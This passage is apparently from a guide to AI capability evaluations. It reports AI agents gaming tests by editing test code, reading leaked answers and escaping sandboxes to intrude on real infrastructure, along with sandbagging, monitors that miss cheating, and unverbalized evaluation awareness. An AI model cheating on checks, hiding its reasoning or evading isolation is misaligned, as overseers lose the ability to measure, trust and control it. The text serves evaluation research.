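A system that has memorised the answer doesn't need to open anything to find it, so the reader sees only a lucky guess or an oddly direct path to the goal. To check for memorisation, evaluators can change the flag and the network's layout and run the task again, or disconnect the network and ask the system for the flag. Garikaparthi and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing research papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended. This protection stops working as developers train newer models on later data.

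If the system can change the test code, a record of file changes will show its edits, but its messages may not mention them. Some changes look like ordinary programming, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds, or adding code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

Faults in the test environment are harder to spot. The transcript shows that the system logged in to a machine, but not that the login should have failed. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had let models reach the public internet during challenges that were supposed to be isolated. A reader who did not know about the intended isolation could have assumed that web access was part of the task.

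Reviewers therefore need to know the intended solution. CAISI's automated reviewers became more reliable when given it, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes an "unintended solution" flag that reviewers could add to their scores. Such a flag will pick up a genuine substitute route as readily as a leaked answer, so it justifies investigating a run but not excluding it.

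Asking the system whether it cheated is less useful. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not reliably admit to attempts at cheating when asked, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their reasoning.

### How often systems take shortcuts

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks from two benchmarks and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written description. A test might require the answer 5 where the description implies 4. The instructions gave priority to the description, so any agent that passed the tests had violated the description.

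GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered to have one wrong expected value, and 54% of those altered to have two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short algorithm problems with one wrong value. AI monitors that read the successful transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had broken the specification for "backward compatibility".

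Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. On algorithm problems with contradictory tests, a prompt telling the agent to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated on 33%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance somewhat. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from solutions written to cope with unexpected tests, so a pass on an impossible task does not always prove a deliberate violation.

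Evaluators can use the same idea to look for leaks in their own tests by closing every known way into the network and running the task again. Any success must then come from a leak, a grader error or an unknown way in. If 299 such runs all fail, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that these three sources together produce a success in fewer than 1% of runs.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that an obviously impossible task leaves an agent unsure what the user wants. They repeated a chess test in which agents could secretly consult a chess engine. GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of 20 games when the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, but the rate fell to 15% when the prompt asked about their ability against "other players".

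CheatBench instead uses tasks that look possible to complete honestly. In each agent task, the user clearly expects honest work, the agent has an opportunity to cheat, and a specific action is defined as cheating. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating. The overall score averages ten categories, from mathematical research to board games, and includes sycophancy, which is measured by how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's views or interests.

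The overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Honest work could not pass the checker in some of these tasks either, although this was harder for the agents to see. In a task about counting jigsaw pieces, the checker rejected the correct number and accepted only a planted one. Honest attempts therefore kept failing, as they would if a system that cannot write exploits took an intrusion test that requires them.

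Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and asking it to submit its own work raised the average to 79.6%. An explicit rule is worth including, but evaluators still have to check whether the system followed it.

We cannot tell from these rates how many exceptions are due to leakage, because CheatBench also counts failed attempts at cheating. AISI's figures also count failed attempts, and include a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Attempts are much more common than successes. CAISI found that every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and no guess was right.

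Hamin and Edelman's figures are closer to what an evaluator needs because they measure the share of runs that succeeded by cheating, which was at least 0.3% on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. In the 500 hypothetical runs by systems classed as unable to write exploits, the Cybench rate would produce one or two false exceptions and the CVE-Bench rate would produce 24. As with grader errors, a leak that barely affects the able systems' results could account for every exception.

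### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

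| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three calculations started from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheating runs as failures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting them as successes gives a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain the very wide interval.

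METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The rule for exceptions can likewise determine whether a necessity claim survives. Suppose all five remaining exceptions in the invented example had relied on leaked answers. The strict claim would be false if evaluators counted them as successes, but it would survive if they discarded them or counted them as failures, because no exceptions would remain. This is another reason to choose the rule in advance. Evaluators should also publish the results under the alternative rules, as METR did.

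### Would the route exist outside the evaluation?

Excluding a run is justified only if the shortcut is an artifact of the test. If an attacker might find a similar shortcut in a real network, the run is evidence against the claim that the capability is necessary, even if the evaluators did not intend the shortcut.

CAISI's definition of solution contamination, one kind of cheating, covers information beyond what "would be available in the realistic setting" that the evaluation imitates. This suggests a test for any shortcut: whether it would exist if nobody were running an evaluation.

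Evaluators first identify what the run could not have succeeded without, such as a file, a password or a missing defence, and then find out why it was there. An answer key or a grading program is there only because of the test, but a weakness in widely used software also exists outside the test, where attackers can use it.

Some shortcuts are clearly artefacts of the test. *AI Safety* (2026) describes evaluations at OpenAI in 2026 in which each challenge required an agent to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a flag. Agents found a way to calculate the correct flags without the exploits. Real networks do not contain flags, so this shortcut would not help an attacker.

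But the same episode also involved a real intrusion in July, when models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations. The intrusion was also cheating under the rules of the test, but an evaluator who discarded it for that reason would lose the best available evidence of what the models could do to a real network.

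Misconfigured tests can also mix artefacts with real attacks. In 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a hacking challenge whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured service on the machine hosting the test and used it to get the flag. In a similar case that AISI reported in 2026, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The faults that started both episodes were artefacts, but an attacker can also find and use a badly configured service outside a test.

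Looking up an answer may also be partly realistic. Real attackers can read public explanations of flaws in a company's software, though they can't download the flag. AISI deliberately left internet access on in its 2026 cyber tests to match what a capable human attacker could do. CAISI allowed only package installation and a list of approved sites in its cyber tests. This restriction keeps out walkthroughs but may also keep out help that attackers would have.

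The same reasoning applies to memory. Success from recalling a memorised flag is an artefact of the test, but a memorised attack on a common program is useful to anyone whose target runs that program. The invented claim is about writing exploits for unfamiliar flaws, so a system that got in by recalling a published exploit would be a real exception, unless the claim covered only networks without publicly known flaws.

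One CVE-Bench task is a harder case. The model had to take a server offline by exploiting a specified flaw, but GPT-4o flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. CAISI classed this as cheating and later added a rule that causing the outcome without exploiting the specified flaw counts as a failure. The rule is sensible for measuring whether a model can exploit the flaw. But if the claim being tested is that taking the server offline requires exploiting the flaw, the rule makes that claim true by definition.

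The flood might not work on a real target, because commercial sites often have defences against floods that a small test server lacks. Evaluators can find out by adding the usual defences to the test server and repeating the attack.

The answer can also depend on how broadly the shortcut is described. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking and defending agents ran from the same management machine, which let the attacker read the defender's instructions and the administrators' passwords in them. Described that specifically, the route is an artefact, because attackers do not normally share a computer with defenders, but reading passwords left in an accessible file is a familiar weakness of real organisations. Evaluators can test which description is relevant by separating the two agents, as the study did, and then putting a password where a careless administrator might leave one. If the attacking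 agent finds it and gets in, the broader description was the relevant one.

Capable systems may often succeed by unintended routes. ExploitGym, which tests whether AI systems can turn known flaws into working attacks, counts captured flags separately from successes that used the assigned flaw. According to a second-hand account in gmagazine, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but had only 157 successes using the assigned flaw. In some runs, agents switched to a more powerful flaw nearby. If that flaw is in real software, an attacker could use it too. Such a run contradicts the claim that an attack requires the assigned flaw, but not the claim that it requires writing an exploit.

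When evaluators cannot tell whether the route a system used also exists outside the test, they should keep the run as an unresolved exception. Wrongly excluding a real route could leave a dangerous system without safeguards, which is worse than making a developer take extra precautions or run another experiment because of an artefact. This rule puts developers at a disadvantage, because nobody can prove that a shortcut has no counterpart anywhere. They therefore need to show only that the run depended on something the test introduced, and that the targets covered by the claim have nothing that would serve the same purpose.

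### Discarding the run, failing it or keeping it

If the route the system used could exist outside the test, the run stays in the table as an exception. If it exists only because of how the test was set up, evaluators can discard the run or count it as a failure. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common.

Counting runs that used a leaked answer as failures makes sense when comparing models' scores, because no model can then gain by cheating. But when the aim is to show that a system can't do a task, it can make the system look safer than the evidence allows. Suppose a system used a leaked answer in 60 of its 100 runs and failed the other 40. If the 60 count as failures, the system has no successes in 100 runs, and its true success rate is below 3.0% with 95% confidence. But only 40 runs tested what it can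 do without the answer, and with no successes in 40 runs, the upper limit at the same confidence is 7.2%.

A system that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. When Anthropic improved its detection of unintended solutions for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, it found 11 in one set of BrowseComp results. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 correctly, so counting all 11 as failures would have been wrong for 8 of them. In another set, Anthropic marked three newly found cases as incorrect without rerunning them, so we don't know how many the model could have solved without the shortcut.

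Discarding runs that used a leak avoids this mistake but can bias the results. Systems may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, so the remaining runs may be on unusually easy tasks. Evaluators also need to discard runs that used the leak and still failed, or they will remove only successes. Closing the leak and rerunning the task is better than either discarding the run or counting it as a failure.

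In the invented example, one of the five remaining exceptions used an answer key. The evaluators had accidentally copied their solution notes into the simulated network, and the system opened the notes, found the inner machine's password and logged in. A real network would not contain an evaluator's solution. The evaluators check whether the system might have got in anyway, but the transcript shows no progress before it opened the notes. They cannot tell how the run would have ended without the notes, so they discard the run. They also search the other 1,199 transcripts and find no other run that opened the notes.

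Excluding that run leaves 4 exceptions in 499 runs by systems classed as lacking the capability, a success rate of 0.8%. Consistency rises from 0.975 to 0.980. Counting the run as a failure would have given almost the same figures, because it is only one run. The evaluators find no leaked answer or test-only shortcut in the other four successes, but they have still only assumed that the systems that produced them could not write exploits.

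## Checking whether the capability was really absent

The four remaining exceptions in the invented example all come from systems that failed a separate test of exploit writing. Failing the test shows only that these systems did not demonstrate the ability under the test's conditions. If one of them could write exploits anyway, it was misclassified, and its successes are not evidence against the claim that the ability is necessary.

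### How an able system fails the test

Evaluators may make too little effort to bring out what a system can do, a problem called weak elicitation. A model may need a different prompt, more time or better tools. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *V3AST-Bench* how much the choice of scaffold can matter. They tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds on 212 harmless programming tasks, and counted a task as within a system's ability only if the system passed it in all four runs.

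The small model Qwen3.5-4B completed 51.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 67.5% in another. With a cut-off of 60%, evaluators would have recorded it as capable in two scaffolds and incapable in three. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 83.5% to 95.3%, and did best in a deliberately simple scaffold rather than in Claude Code, which its own developer makes. No scaffold was best for every model, so evaluators who try only one will probably underrate some systems.

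Some scaffolds put certain models at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues did not run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each scaffold drops the other family's stored reasoning when it replays the conversation. They also reran attempts that exceeded the time limit instead of counting them as failures.

A test may also differ from the task. Suppose the exploit test allows only one attempt, while the intrusion task lets the system run its code, read the error message and try again. A system that needs error messages to correct its code will fail the test but still write working exploits during the intrusion.

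A system may also score low because it refuses. A system that declines to write an exploit when a test question asks for one without context may write one halfway through a long task, where the request looks like ordinary work. Or a system may deliberately perform below its ability, which evaluators cannot distinguish from real inability by the score alone.

### Attempts and cut-offs

Even a well-designed test can misjudge a system by chance. Suppose the invented test had 40 problems and a cut-off of 50%, and one of the five failing systems solved 18. Its score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%, so we can't conclude that the system's true success rate is below the cut-off. A system with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 18 or fewer problems 32% of the time.

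To show with 95% confidence that a system is below 50%, a 40-problem test needs a score of 14 or lower. A score of 45% would be low enough only on a test of about 270 or more problems. Wilcox, in *An Approach to Measuring the Achievement or Proficiency of an Examinee*, similarly concluded that school tests may need to be substantially longer to allow for errors on individual questions.

The rule evaluators use to decide from a set of attempts whether a capability is present often matters more than the length of the test. The table shows the probability that they will record a capability as present under three rules, assuming the attempts are independent.

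| System's true success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least 20 successes in 40 | Success in all of 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 41% |

A system that writes a working exploit in 20% of its attempts will almost certainly fail a test with a 50% cut-off. But in 100 intrusion runs with one attempt each, it would have a working exploit in about 20. It is reasonable to call this system unable if "able" means reliable, but for the claim that nobody gets in without an exploit, the capability is absent only if the system's rate of writing working exploits is close to zero.

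Lowering the cut-off, like widening the definition of exploit writing, removes exceptions but makes it harder to show that the developer's own system lacks the capability. The developer has to use the same cut-off to judge exceptions and to test its own system.

### Paired capability tasks

Building a capability test from the task itself is one way to keep the two similar. Feng and colleagues gave each of their 212 risky tasks a "capability twin", which keeps the relevant work but removes the trap. For example, one risky task asks the agent to merge code although a required check keeps failing. In the twin, the check passes. The same model works on both in the same scaffold, and programs check the results.

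An agent that never leaks a password may be careful, or it may not have got far enough to leak anything. To avoid mistaking incompetence for good behaviour, they scored safety only on tasks whose twins the system had passed in all four runs. They counted a task as harmful if harm occurred in any of its four risky runs.

Those rules suit that purpose, but they would create false exceptions in a study of necessity. Suppose a harm strictly requires a skill that a system manages to apply in 80% of runs, and the system causes the harm whenever it applies the skill. It would almost certainly cause the harm at least once in four risky runs, but about 59% of the time it would also fail at least one of the four twin runs. Evaluators would then record a harmful success without the skill, even though the system had used the skill every time it caused harm. An evaluator testing necessity should therefore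 judge both tasks by the same rule, such as at least one success in an equal number of runs.

A harmless twin should reduce refusals but does not eliminate them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may fail the twin because it could not do the work or because it refused a benign request, and that their programs cannot distinguish the two. When an agent causes harm in the risky task but fails the twin, they take this as a sign of possible over-refusal or of a mismatch in difficulty or grading between the two tasks. The benchmark leaves these cases out of its safety score, but an evaluator of a necessity claim needs to investigate them, because excluding them would remove the exceptions to the claim.

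### Models with guesses and slips

Teachers had this problem long before AI evaluators did. A teacher may believe that pupils must be able to subtract to do long division, and then find one who passes the division test but fails the subtraction test. The belief may be wrong, or the pupil may be able to subtract and have made a careless mistake on the subtraction test.

White and Clark (1973), in *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, derived a statistical test of the hypothesis that everyone who has one skill also has another. They give formulas for two or three questions per skill. In an AI evaluation, the first skill would be success at the intrusion task and the second would be exploit writing.

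The reason for asking more than one question is that disagreement between the answers reveals the error rate. Take a separate invented example in which 60 systems each face two exploit problems. Let π be the share that have the skill and s the probability that an able system fails a problem, known as a slip. If systems without the skill never solve one, the expected shares are

both solved: π(1 − s)²

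exactly one solved: 2π·s(1 − s)

neither solved: π·s² + (1 − π)

Suppose 32 systems solve both problems, 16 solve one and 12 solve neither. Let π be the share of systems with the skill and s the chance that such a system slips on a problem. Dividing the second expression, 2πs(1 − s), by the first, π(1 − s)², gives 2s/(1 − s) = 16/32, so s is 0.2. The first expression then gives π = 0.83, or 50 systems with the skill. Only 48 systems solved at least one problem, so about two of the 12 that solved neither probably have the skill. With one problem per system, evaluators could not have separated slips from inability.

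The method can then estimate the share of test-takers who have the higher skill without the lower one, which should be zero if the lower skill is necessary. Owston (1979), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the “Test of Inclusion”*, uses this estimate and its variance to test the hypothesis.

Later work, known as cognitive diagnosis models, extends the idea to many skills at once and infers which ones a person has from their right and wrong answers. In the simplest model, DINA, each question has a slip rate for people who have all the skills it requires and a guess rate for everyone else. For exploit writing, a "guess" would include passing a test problem by remembering its published solution.

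A person can have or lack each of three skills, which gives eight possible patterns. If the first skill is a prerequisite for the second and the second for the third, four of those patterns are ruled out, such as having only the third skill. *Validating attribute hierarchies in cognitive diagnosis models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first fits a model that allows all eight patterns, then tests whether the estimated shares of people with the ruled-out patterns differ from zero by more than the uncertainty in those estimates would explain.

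The first model allows every pattern, which matters for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a wrong assumption about prerequisites makes the model classify people less accurately. A model with the necessity claim built in would also have to classify every system that got in as able to write exploits, so it could never show an exception.

These methods have limits even when used in schools. Barton wrote in *A Simple Technique for Improving the Quality of Parameter Estimates* that White and Clark's procedure and its main rival both "suffer from serious inadequacies". A sample of twelve AI systems is also far smaller than the sample of pupils in an ordinary study, and several of the systems may come from the same developer.

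A more basic difficulty is that such models usually assume that slips, where a system fails despite having the ability, are independent of each other. A system that refuses every exploit problem, or lacks a tool that all of them require, will fail every time, just as a system without the ability would. Repeating the test makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but evaluators have to change the test to find out whether refusal or a missing tool caused the failures.

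### Correcting the count

The correction for grader errors also works for errors in recording whether the system used the capability. Suppose that evaluators read each transcript to see whether the system wrote an exploit. If all 200 successes in the original table involved an exploit and the evaluators missed it 3% of the time, they should expect six apparent exceptions, which is the number they recorded.

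Let D be the number of recorded exceptions and T the number of successes. Let s now be the share of successes with the capability that the record misses, and h the share of successes without it that the record wrongly credits with it. Then

estimated real exceptions = (D − s·T) / (1 − s − h)

Four of the 198 remaining successes are recorded as lacking the capability. Suppose the record never shows the capability in a success that lacked it (h = 0). The estimated number of true exceptions is then 2.0 if the record misses the capability in 1% of the successes that had it, and practically zero if it misses 2%. If h is 20% instead, the estimate at a 1% miss rate rises to 2.6.

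Small changes in s therefore determine whether the claim appears to hold. Evaluators can measure s by taking runs where a network log or other independent evidence proves there was an exploit, and counting how often transcript readers miss it. With a miss rate of 1%, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing four or more apparent exceptions even if none were real.

When a separate test checks for the capability, one wrong result mislabels all 100 runs of a system. The formula works poorly for errors grouped this way, so it is better to retest the doubtful systems.

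### What a single error can do to a claim

The political scientist Simon Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013), measured how sensitive conclusions about necessary and sufficient conditions are to mistakes in the data. He used a published analysis of 16 countries, seven of which had a strong welfare state. That analysis found that strong unions and a corporatist industrial system, combined with either a strong left party or sociocultural homogeneity, were sufficient for a strong welfare state.

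He then deliberately miscoded the outcome for one country at a time and repeated the analysis. The conclusion changed for four of the 16 countries, or 25%. When he miscoded two countries at a time, it changed for more than 60% of the pairs. He cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs, so one or two errors in 16 countries is not an extreme assumption.

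Of the seven strong welfare states in the data, only Ireland lacked a strong left party. If the researchers wrongly recorded Ireland's welfare state as strong, correcting that entry would make a strong left party look strictly necessary. Belgium is likewise the only exception that keeps sociocultural homogeneity from looking strictly necessary.

Hug miscoded only the outcome, which corresponds to a grader error. He expects mistakes about the conditions to be even harder to assess, but some of their effects are easy to see in his table. All seven strong welfare states have strong unions, so miscoding the unions in any one of them would create the first exception to the claim that strong unions are necessary for a strong welfare state.

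He also applied Braumoeller and Goertz's test, which allows for measurement error, to the Irish exception. One of the ten countries without a strong left party had a strong welfare state. The 95% confidence interval for this share starts at 0.5%, well below the 6% error rate that one mistake in 16 cases would imply, so the test does not reject the claim that a strong left party is necessary. But by his calculation, the test would have failed to reject a false claim almost 60% of the time. A developer who reports that measurement error could explain the exceptions should also report how often the test would have detected a real exception.

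### What clustering can tell

Suppose that two of the four remaining exceptions come from the system that scored 18 out of 40 and the other two come one each from two other systems. The pair is only weak evidence that there is something special about that system, because if four exceptions fell at random on five systems with equal numbers of runs, at least two would share a system 81% of the time. All four coming from one system would be stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time.

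Even if the exceptions really do cluster in one system, the test may have classified that system correctly, and the system may have found another way to do the task. Exceptions spread over many systems may come from a method that any system can occasionally find rather than from scattered test errors. The pattern therefore only helps evaluators decide what to check first.

The success rate also helps to check whether a system was misclassified. The seven systems that passed the exploit test get in 28% of the time on average, so a misclassified system of average strength should have produced about 28 exceptions in 100 runs. A system that produced only two must be much worse at the rest of the task, even if it can write exploits. The test score is a stronger reason to suspect misclassification, because 18 out of 40 is close to the cut-off. If the other four systems solved none of the 40 problems,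 a slightly different cut-off would not change their classification.

### Equal effort for every system

Evaluators can retest the system with better prompts and more attempts. But if they retest only systems that produced exceptions, they make the claim that the capability is necessary unfalsifiable in practice, because each new exception leads to another search for the capability, and they can stop searching as soon as the system passes a test for it.

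Chance alone can produce that result. A system with a true success rate of 45% has about a 32% chance of reaching the 50% cut-off on one 40-problem test. If evaluators give it five such tests and count only the best score, it has an 85% chance of passing.

Hug criticizes a similar habit in social research. Bernhard Ebbinghaus and Jelle Visser found that Italy did not fit their explanation of trade-union membership, and they suspected measurement error, among other causes. They did not consider whether measurement error might also have affected the countries that did fit.

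Selective retesting distorts the figures even when every new verdict is correct. Suppose evaluators retest only the system with two exceptions and rightly reclassify it as having the capability. The other four systems then have two successes in 399 runs, or 0.5%. But if two of those four had no exceptions and would also have passed with the same help, their 200 failed runs should be excluded too, leaving two successes in 199 runs, or 1.0%.

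Evaluators should retest every system with the same effort, including those that passed the first test and those that never produced an exception. They should set the prompts, tools, time, number of attempts and cut-off before the retest, and accept the result whether or not it shows the capability. The system that the developer wants to call safe needs the same treatment. If exceptions disappear only when evaluators try hard to find the capability, a quick test can't establish that a new system lacks it.

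The retest should also use the same tools as the harmful task. If it supplies a debugger that was missing from the intrusion runs, a pass does not show that the system could write exploits during those runs. But if both used a weak set-up, the results would be poor evidence of what an attacker with better tools could achieve. It is best to use the strongest available set-up for both, and rerun the intrusion task if the first round used a weaker one.

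In the invented example, the evaluators look again at the system that scored 18 out of 40 and find that it refused 14 of the problems. It solved 18 of the 26 it attempted, or 69%, and it never refused during the intrusion task. The evaluators then write 120 new problems that ask for the same work on a practice program that plainly belongs to the user. They give these problems to all 12 systems, along with the tools from the intrusion task, which were already the strongest available.

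The suspect system solves 84 of the 120 problems, or 70%, with a confidence interval of about 61% to 77%. The transcripts of its two successful intrusions also show it writing a working exploit for an unfamiliar flaw. The seven systems that passed the first test pass again, and the other four solve none of the problems. The evaluators therefore reclassify only the suspect system and move all 100 of its runs, including the 98 failures.

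| Invented example after the retest | Capability present (8 systems) | Capability absent, on the evaluators' record (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 196 | 2 |
| Run fails | 604 | 397 |
| All runs | 800 | 399 |

Consistency rises from 0.980 to 0.990, and the success rate without the capability falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%, even if the runs are independent and the four systems are alike.

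The retest makes it unlikely that the four remaining systems are good at writing exploits, but it can't rule out a rare success. A system that solves none of 120 problems may still have a true success rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Each of the two remaining exceptions is a single success in about 100 runs, but neither transcript contains an exploit.

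## Checking whether the capability was used without showing in the transcript

In the invented example, neither transcript of the two remaining exceptions contains an exploit, but the systems may still have written one. A model produces each word by passing numbers, called activations, through many internal layers, and it can do some of its work there without writing it down. Its written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. A tool or a second AI agent may also have supplied the missing step and left the evidence in a separate record.

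### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They test this by asking the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research had found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates depend partly on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage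 points apart.

A reader who sees only a model's final answer misses much more than one who also sees the reasoning. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the answer did not reveal the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

If transcript readers missed exploit writing at that 11.8% rate, 200 successes that all used an exploit would produce about 24 apparent exceptions. The comparison is loose, because a model can use a hint in passing, while an exploit has to exist somewhere before it can run. The hint studies show that models often fail to mention an influence, but they do not measure how often a model uses a skill without it showing in the transcript.

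### What models can do without writing it down

Hagendorff (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, gave 18 models reasoning problems to solve before writing anything. Each model had to indicate its answer by which language it used to begin its reply. GPT-4.5 did best, with 74.7% correct, and newer models may do better.

Models can do less of their reasoning silently on harder problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at different points. With no written reasoning, the models still solved about 20% of simple maths problems in languages including French and Chinese. On competition maths, they showed hardly any sign of having reached the answer before writing out the steps.

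Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. Much of the written reasoning on these questions was therefore for show. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to need the reasoning they wrote.

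Hidden work is therefore more plausible for a short step than for a long plan, though this also depends on how developers build the model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through something people can read. A design that replaced written reasoning with internal loops would score higher. The measure can be used to estimate how much work a system could do out of view, but not to determine what it did in a particular run.

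A model might analyse a software flaw silently and then write the exploit in one go, but it has to output the code to attack a machine with it. Evaluators who suspect hidden exploit writing should therefore search the network logs, saved files and tool records first. Planning and awareness of being tested are harder to trace because they can occur without leaving such records.

### What activations can reveal

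*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read unspoken reasoning steps from the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appears in the lens's list.

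Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" then changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is much better evidence than just finding the word, because it shows that the model used the hidden step.

A blank reading is less informative. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some processing does not appear in it. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a system wrote no exploit just because the lens shows no exploit-related words.

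Researchers have paid particular attention to unspoken awareness of being tested, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from AISI. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought that awareness had fallen. However, asking afterwards may prompt a recognition that was absent during the task.

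Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates activations into text. The method found signs of test awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, the signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. The lower rate in real conversations is reassuring, but nobody has an independent record of what the model recognized to check the translations against.

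Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations in six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet a judge detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with the judge's. A probe may respond partly to differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

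Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case with a known answer. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether methods built on the original model could predict the sign from the trained model's activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, the best version of the Jacobian lens had 0.717, and an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations, had 0.632. The sign is an imperfect label for test recognition, because the model responded mainly to exam-like formats and often ignored other clues.

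A score of 0.717 is too weak to establish whether the model was aware in a single run. If the readings for aware and unaware runs followed bell curves of equal width, a reading above the midpoint would only about double the odds of awareness. A detector of hidden exploit writing would need its own validation and might score higher or lower.

### Steps supplied by tools and other agents

Suppose the invented system asked a second agent to write the exploit, and the evaluation software stored that agent's messages in another file. The main transcript would show a request for help followed by a successful intrusion. If the second agent is part of the system under test, the system as a whole did write an exploit, and the evaluators should have included that agent in the capability test.

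A system may also find help during the run, such as an exploit-writing program on one of the machines it enters. If the claim is about what the model can write by itself, the run is a real exception, and a dangerous one if attackers can obtain similar programs. If the claim covers the model together with anything it can reach, the run is consistent with it.

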